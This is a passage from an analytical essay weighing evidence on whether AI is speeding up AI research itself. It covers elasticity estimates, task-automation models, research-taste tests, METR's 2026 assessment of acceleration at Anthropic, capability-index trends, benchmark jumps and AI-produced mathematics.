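They then measured hardware by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. The results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive. Better algorithms don't help in this version because they increase the effective computing available for experiments and the effective size of the largest model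 by the same proportion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they pieced together some wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also didn't know how much computing most companies used for research. A news report had put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second version needs to measure. They concede that the second version's result could be badly wrong.

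The first version is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would limit the gain from unlimited labour. At 0.89, with equal weights, the limit would be roughly 300-fold, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1. The data also describe companies with human researchers, and the same σ may not apply to a company with a million AI researchers and the same computers as before.

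The choice between the two versions depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a researcher can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many. A one-off improvement would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion. But if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments, better research would keep replacing hardware, and a fixed number of computers would be much less of a limit.

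### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Without adding computers, a company can get more research from AI by making it run on less computing power or by making it able to do more of the research tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion requires both. He objects to models that add up research labour because they imply that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

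In his own model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. If σ between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of them, research output can rise at most fourfold, however cheap the AI becomes. Output doubles because the automated half takes almost no effort, and doubles again because humans can put twice as much work into each remaining task. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold increase.

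AI that can do more tasks is not enough either. If the company's computers can supply only as much AI labour as it has human labour, output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly everything, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates both requirements from recent trends. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

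To estimate the share of tasks that AI can do, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes just under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing. That gives a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

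Because all of these inputs are uncertain, he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| AI improves fast enough in both respects | 49% |
| Only the range of tasks grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only the running cost falls fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of combinations that produced an intelligence explosion, drawn from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. His more robust result is that the cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations. That cost is also the quantity researchers know least about. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for cost improvements produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

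Estimates of this kind of progress range from a gain of about 9% a year to a more than threefold gain a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger models contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have depended on growing computing capacity, and that part would not continue if capacity stopped growing.

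The largest gap in Tadepalli's model is that it leaves out experiments. Its computers only run AI researchers, so the hardware limit in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate can't appear. If that estimate is right, research would stall even if both of his conditions held. His measure of ability is also questionable for research taste. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist five minutes, but that doesn't make the choice as easy for an AI as other five-minute tasks.

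### Refinement and rare ideas

Extra hardware allows more attempts, but their results depend on how people search. In Yin and Wang's model of performance records, going from 1,000 attempts to 1,000,000 only doubles the number of records if every attempt is a fresh guess (records grow as ln n, where n is the number of attempts), but raises it about 500-fold if people can refine the best solution so far (n/ln n). This is an illustration, not a forecast for AI. The model counts records regardless of their importance, and a large training experiment costs far more than an entry in a programming contest.

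In the model, it takes two attempts on average to improve a component with a score of 0.5 but a hundred to improve one with a score of 0.99. The searchers can't see these scores, so they spend most of their attempts on components that are already good. A researcher with the taste to tell which part of a design was weakest would set more records with the same hardware and spend less time on plateaus.

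Amodei thinks the quality of research matters most in biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of the field's progress, and that brilliant AI systems doing research could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. He notes that the same scientists tend to make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill. A cleverer researcher might also have shortened the 25 years that CRISPR took.

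Neither argument is conclusive. Successful scientists attract money and talented students, which helps them succeed again. Much of the delay in developing CRISPR was spent finding out what the repeated DNA did, and several people are often working on a major invention at once, which suggests that the right tools and data matter as much as rare insight. Amodei also accepts that slow experiments and missing data would limit even a very intelligent researcher.

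Anthropic takes a different view of AI research. It says ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which AI can increasingly do for them. If so, progress would depend mainly on tools and resources. Both views could be right, since biology and AI are different fields. Deciding between them would require knowing how much of the total gain came from the rare ideas, which we can't tell from the number of such ideas.

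If refining each big idea eventually yields less and less, automating the refinement could make progress more uneven. Suppose researchers take ten years to exploit a new idea, and the next one comes along just as they finish. If AI did the same work in one year but new ideas still came once a decade, progress would surge for a year and then stall for nine, and would be no faster over the whole decade. To speed up progress over decades, AI would also have to find new ideas sooner.

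### Can AI learn research taste?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes taste central to its predictions. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do all of an AI company's coding and choose research directions as well as the company's best people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

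A common reply is that research taste comes from experience. Researchers learn which ideas are promising by seeing many fail, and in AI this requires hardware to run experiments. If only large experiments reveal which ideas matter, a hardware shortage slows the development of taste as well as the research itself. However, an AI can learn from the records of every experiment a company has run, far more than a human can remember. That might let it develop much more taste per experiment, but it would still lack results from experiments at sizes nobody has tried.

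Anthropic has tested something close to taste. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

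The improvement is probably real, though each percentage has a margin of error of almost nine points. Anthropic chose moments when it already knew the human had made a poor choice, so the result doesn't mean the model has better judgment than its researchers. An AI judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. The test measures how well the model picks the next step in an investigation somebody else has started, which is a small part of deciding what to investigate.

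### AI as a researcher

AI systems do best when someone else has set the goal and progress is easy to measure. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another project, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but humans had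 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that small experiments may not be able to replace large ones.

AI agents do worse when experts judge the research itself. In a 2026 study, Kirgis and co-authors gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the common observation that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth finding out.

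Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each one. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work after a general request and a person approved the result. It led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed 35% of the time, according to Globaia.

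That agreement is reassuring, but the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if people then had to wait for hardware or review. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that matter most. Epoch AI, a research group, has drawn up a similar map of 62 tasks in AI research. Its best guess is that AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, but that people still choose what to work on and how to divide up computing capacity.

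OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announces that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing no improvement on real research tasks.

### Has AI research itself sped up?

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up research at a leading company. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

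The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on it since October 2025, up from about 15 a year before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

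Anthropic's employees reported much bigger gains in informal polls, where users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, and an earlier survey gives another reason to doubt them. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of studies in which people had overestimated the benefit.

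But even if the twelvefold figure for each employee were right, the company's pace could have increased much less. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, twelve times as much labour on fixed hardware raises research output only 1.8-fold. This is only an illustration, and its match with METR's estimate is not evidence that σ is 0.5, because Anthropic's hardware was growing and the poll is unreliable.

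METR's estimate could be too high for several reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which AI companies also find easiest to train for. Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Including other companies' models reduces the acceleration from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. The lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was merely catching up, but too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

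The data also don't show whether the pace is still rising. A single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by steady progress, would explain the scores of its public models fairly well. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that it fits those scores but thinks the newer internal models rule out a single jump. Other commentators still consider one possible. In the AI Futures Project's model, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next.

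METR's report led the forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given one a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all six forecasters who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That is a large change to base on one company's data, particularly since METR judged that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR also saw no clear shortage of computing, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress over the next year, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in it.

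Anthropic's position has also shifted. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

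Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the missing details would help show whether the gains came from better ideas or from more experiments.

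## What AI's own record shows

AI has a short history, but companies and independent researchers test nearly every new model on the same tasks, so its record is unusually detailed. Scores on single tests often stay near zero for a while and then rise sharply. Measures that combine many tests have risen more evenly, and clearly began to rise faster during 2024.

### A steady index with one change of pace

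The Epoch Capabilities Index scores AI models using more than fifty tests. Its scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out, using data up to September 2026. Models that answer directly improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024.

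Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* covered scores from December 2021 onward and found that the pace of improvement rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but both analyses suggest that the pace roughly doubled.

There was also a jump in September 2024, when the line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the older line. That is about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, too little to count in the AI Impacts survey, which recorded only jumps of at least ten years of progress. The change in slope mattered more, since two years at 14 points a year instead of 6 adds another 16 points.

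Even this index has had plateaus. GPT-4 held the record from March 2023 until the end of February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. According to Globaia, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out. This is a little surprising, because Yin and Wang expect that when the method behind a record is secret, the record holder is the most likely to break it. Either the leading companies' methods don't stay secret for long, or several companies are close enough to the frontier to take the lead without knowing them.

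### Did the pace rise once, or is it still rising?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process.

Two separate lines gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the index itself, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a combination of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or is still speeding up.

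The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools, and companies have not been training them to work that way. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. Still, the measures that did speed up mostly test programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

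The newest result is ambiguous too. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% chance of a result between 164.5 and 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top of that range. This could be the start of a steeper climb, but it's only one model. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests. GPT-4's score was 126 in the September data and 122 in November, so the scale has stretched somewhat, at least at the lower end.

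METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled depends partly on when one dates the change. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86-fold. If it came with Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, growth rose 4.28-fold, to 67.4 points a year. The larger figure is weak evidence of a lasting trend because it comes almost entirely from one jump over two months.

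Epoch AI's scores also suggest that Anthropic was partly catching up. Its best model was 3 points behind the record at the end of September 2025, and the company set the record in June 2026. Over those eight months, Anthropic's best score rose by about 22 points a year, while the record for all companies rose by about 18. Both rates are above the long-run rate of 14, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so rates over such a short period are unreliable.

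### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, appears to have sped up even more. The doubling time depends on how far back one starts, as METR's figures from January 2026 show:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

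This pattern fits steady acceleration, but a single increase in 2024 would also produce it, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found a similar change in an earlier version of the data and warned that it might come from METR's choice of tasks. Most of those tasks involve writing software, which companies have worked especially hard to automate.

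The time horizon also can't show whether the pace is still rising, because the best models had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why a test score can leap

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, though the comparison isn't exact because Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between. The underlying ability may have grown quite steadily even though the scores rose in a burst.

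Epoch AI's model of test results explains why. It gives each AI system an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. This is a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If a is 1 and all the questions are equally hard, we can work backwards from a score to an ability:

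θ − b = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 5% gives −2.9 and a score of 97.6% gives 3.7, so ability rose by about 6.6 units in 14 months. If it had risen by the same amount every month, the scores would have been:

| Months since July 2025 | Ability relative to difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 2 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 26% |
| 6 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 70% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 86% |
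| 12 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 97.6% |

The score rises 7 points in the first two months, 22 points in the fifth and sixth months, and less than 4 points in the last two. Someone who watched only the score would see a slow start, a burst and a plateau, even though ability improved at a constant rate.

Two end points can't prove that the climb was steady, but one result in between fits quite well. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, scored 87.8% according to Vellum, a software company that reproduces OpenAI's table of scores. A steady climb would have reached about 91% by then. But scores close to the ceiling are imprecise. The published percentages match 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41, and one fewer correct answer would lower GPT-6 Astra's estimated ability by 0.7 units, or about six weeks of progress.

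The calculation also assumes that all the problems are equally hard. If their difficulty varies widely, a system has to gain more than 6.6 units of ability to get from the easiest to the hardest. The logistic curve shows that a score can leap without a similar leap in ability, but it doesn't show that ability grew slowly.

Scores on another test, ARC-AGI-3, rose even faster. The test consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The best score was 0.5% soon after the test's release in March 2026 and 62.7% in early September. That is a rise of 5.8 units on the same scale in under six months, or about twice as many units per month as on FrontierMath. Units may not be comparable between tests, though, and the ARC-AGI-3 score also rewards solving a game in few moves, so it isn't simply the share of correct answers.

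AI's results on other tests haven't jumped. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well AI can operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for a model OpenAI had released two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also took about half as long per task, which the score doesn't reflect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in July AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complicated board game.

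Designers also build new tests around what current models can't do, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero. The sharpest rises then attract the most attention. The broad index partly avoids these effects by estimating ability across many tests. It is smooth partly because of this averaging and partly because its logistic model removes the flat ends of each test's curve.

### Hardware and ideas multiply each other

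AI could have improved because companies used more computing power or because researchers found better methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to separate these causes by comparing models' abilities with the computing power used to train them. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. That is twice the annual gain used in the central estimate of the returns ratio, but well within the range of published figures.

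But the two causes may not be separable. An old way of sorting a list takes about n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n. Suppose a computer can carry out a million steps in the time available, and a newer one can carry out a billion:

| | Million-step computer | Billion-step computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,000 items | about 32,000 items |
| Better method | about 63,000 items | about 40 million items |

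The better computer alone multiplies the length of the list by 32, and the better method alone by 63. Together they multiply it by 40,000, compared with about 2,000 if their effects were independent. The increase can't be divided into a hardware share and a method share, because the better method lengthens the list by a far larger factor on the faster computer.

AI training has worked in much the same way. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues found that most of the gain in efficiency depended on scale, and they traced it mainly to two changes. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

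A burst of ideas can look like smooth progress. The Transformer was essentially one invention, but its advantage kept growing for years as companies built larger computers. Smooth progress in AI is therefore only weak evidence that the ideas behind it arrived steadily.

Progress was also uneven over the longer history of computing. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the improvement of 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one kind of problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better methods as from better hardware. An average across all the families would hide the many that had barely improved for decades.

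### AI users publish more, on fewer topics

The largest study of AI's effect on other sciences is *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with its classifications.

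Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members.

These differences don't show that AI tripled anyone's output. If a single AI paper is enough to make someone an AI user, prolific researchers have more chances to qualify. Suppose every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. Someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared researchers with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection. But ambitious people may also be quicker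 to adopt new tools.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another language model to place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then measured how much of the space random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers clustered around topics with plenty of existing data. Scientists who built on an AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less than those who built on other papers.

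Hao and colleagues overstate this when they call it a contraction of science. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so a slightly narrower range among those papers can't narrow the whole of science by 4.63%. The greater worry is that if most researchers moved to problems with abundant data in the future, they might speed up established fields but open fewer new ones, and Holton thought science's continued growth depended on new branches.

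The study is therefore good evidence that AI use is associated with more output and more attention, but not that science is advancing faster. Most of its data also come from before researchers had access to capable language models, let alone systems that can carry out long projects.

### Discoveries that a computer can check

Verified discoveries would be better evidence of faster progress than papers. Software flaws are one example, since an engineer can usually confirm whether a flaw is real. Epoch AI found that disclosures of software flaws rose sharply after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding them on a large scale. Some of the rise may have come from people looking harder.

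Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof is either valid or not. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and Epoch AI has turned some of them into a test for AI. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68. With so few successes, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 10%. Even a low rate is remarkable for questions that mathematicians had left open. Later models can attempt the same set of problems, and if they solve a larger share, that would be evidence of acceleration, at least for problems of this kind.

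In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web, one manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry.

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a paper that merely looks convincing, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and decide whether the result matters. The successes alone also don't give a success rate. Getting 722 results would be extraordinary if the model attempted a thousand problems, but much less so if it attempted a million.

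AI can now produce a great deal of mathematics, some of it checked more carefully than most human work, but the manuscripts don't yet show that mathematics is advancing faster. Biologists could judge AlphaFold2 quickly by comparing its predictions with measured structures. Mathematicians have no similarly quick way to judge how much a theorem adds to a field. They will have to read the results and try to build on them, and a few theorems could matter more than all the rest.
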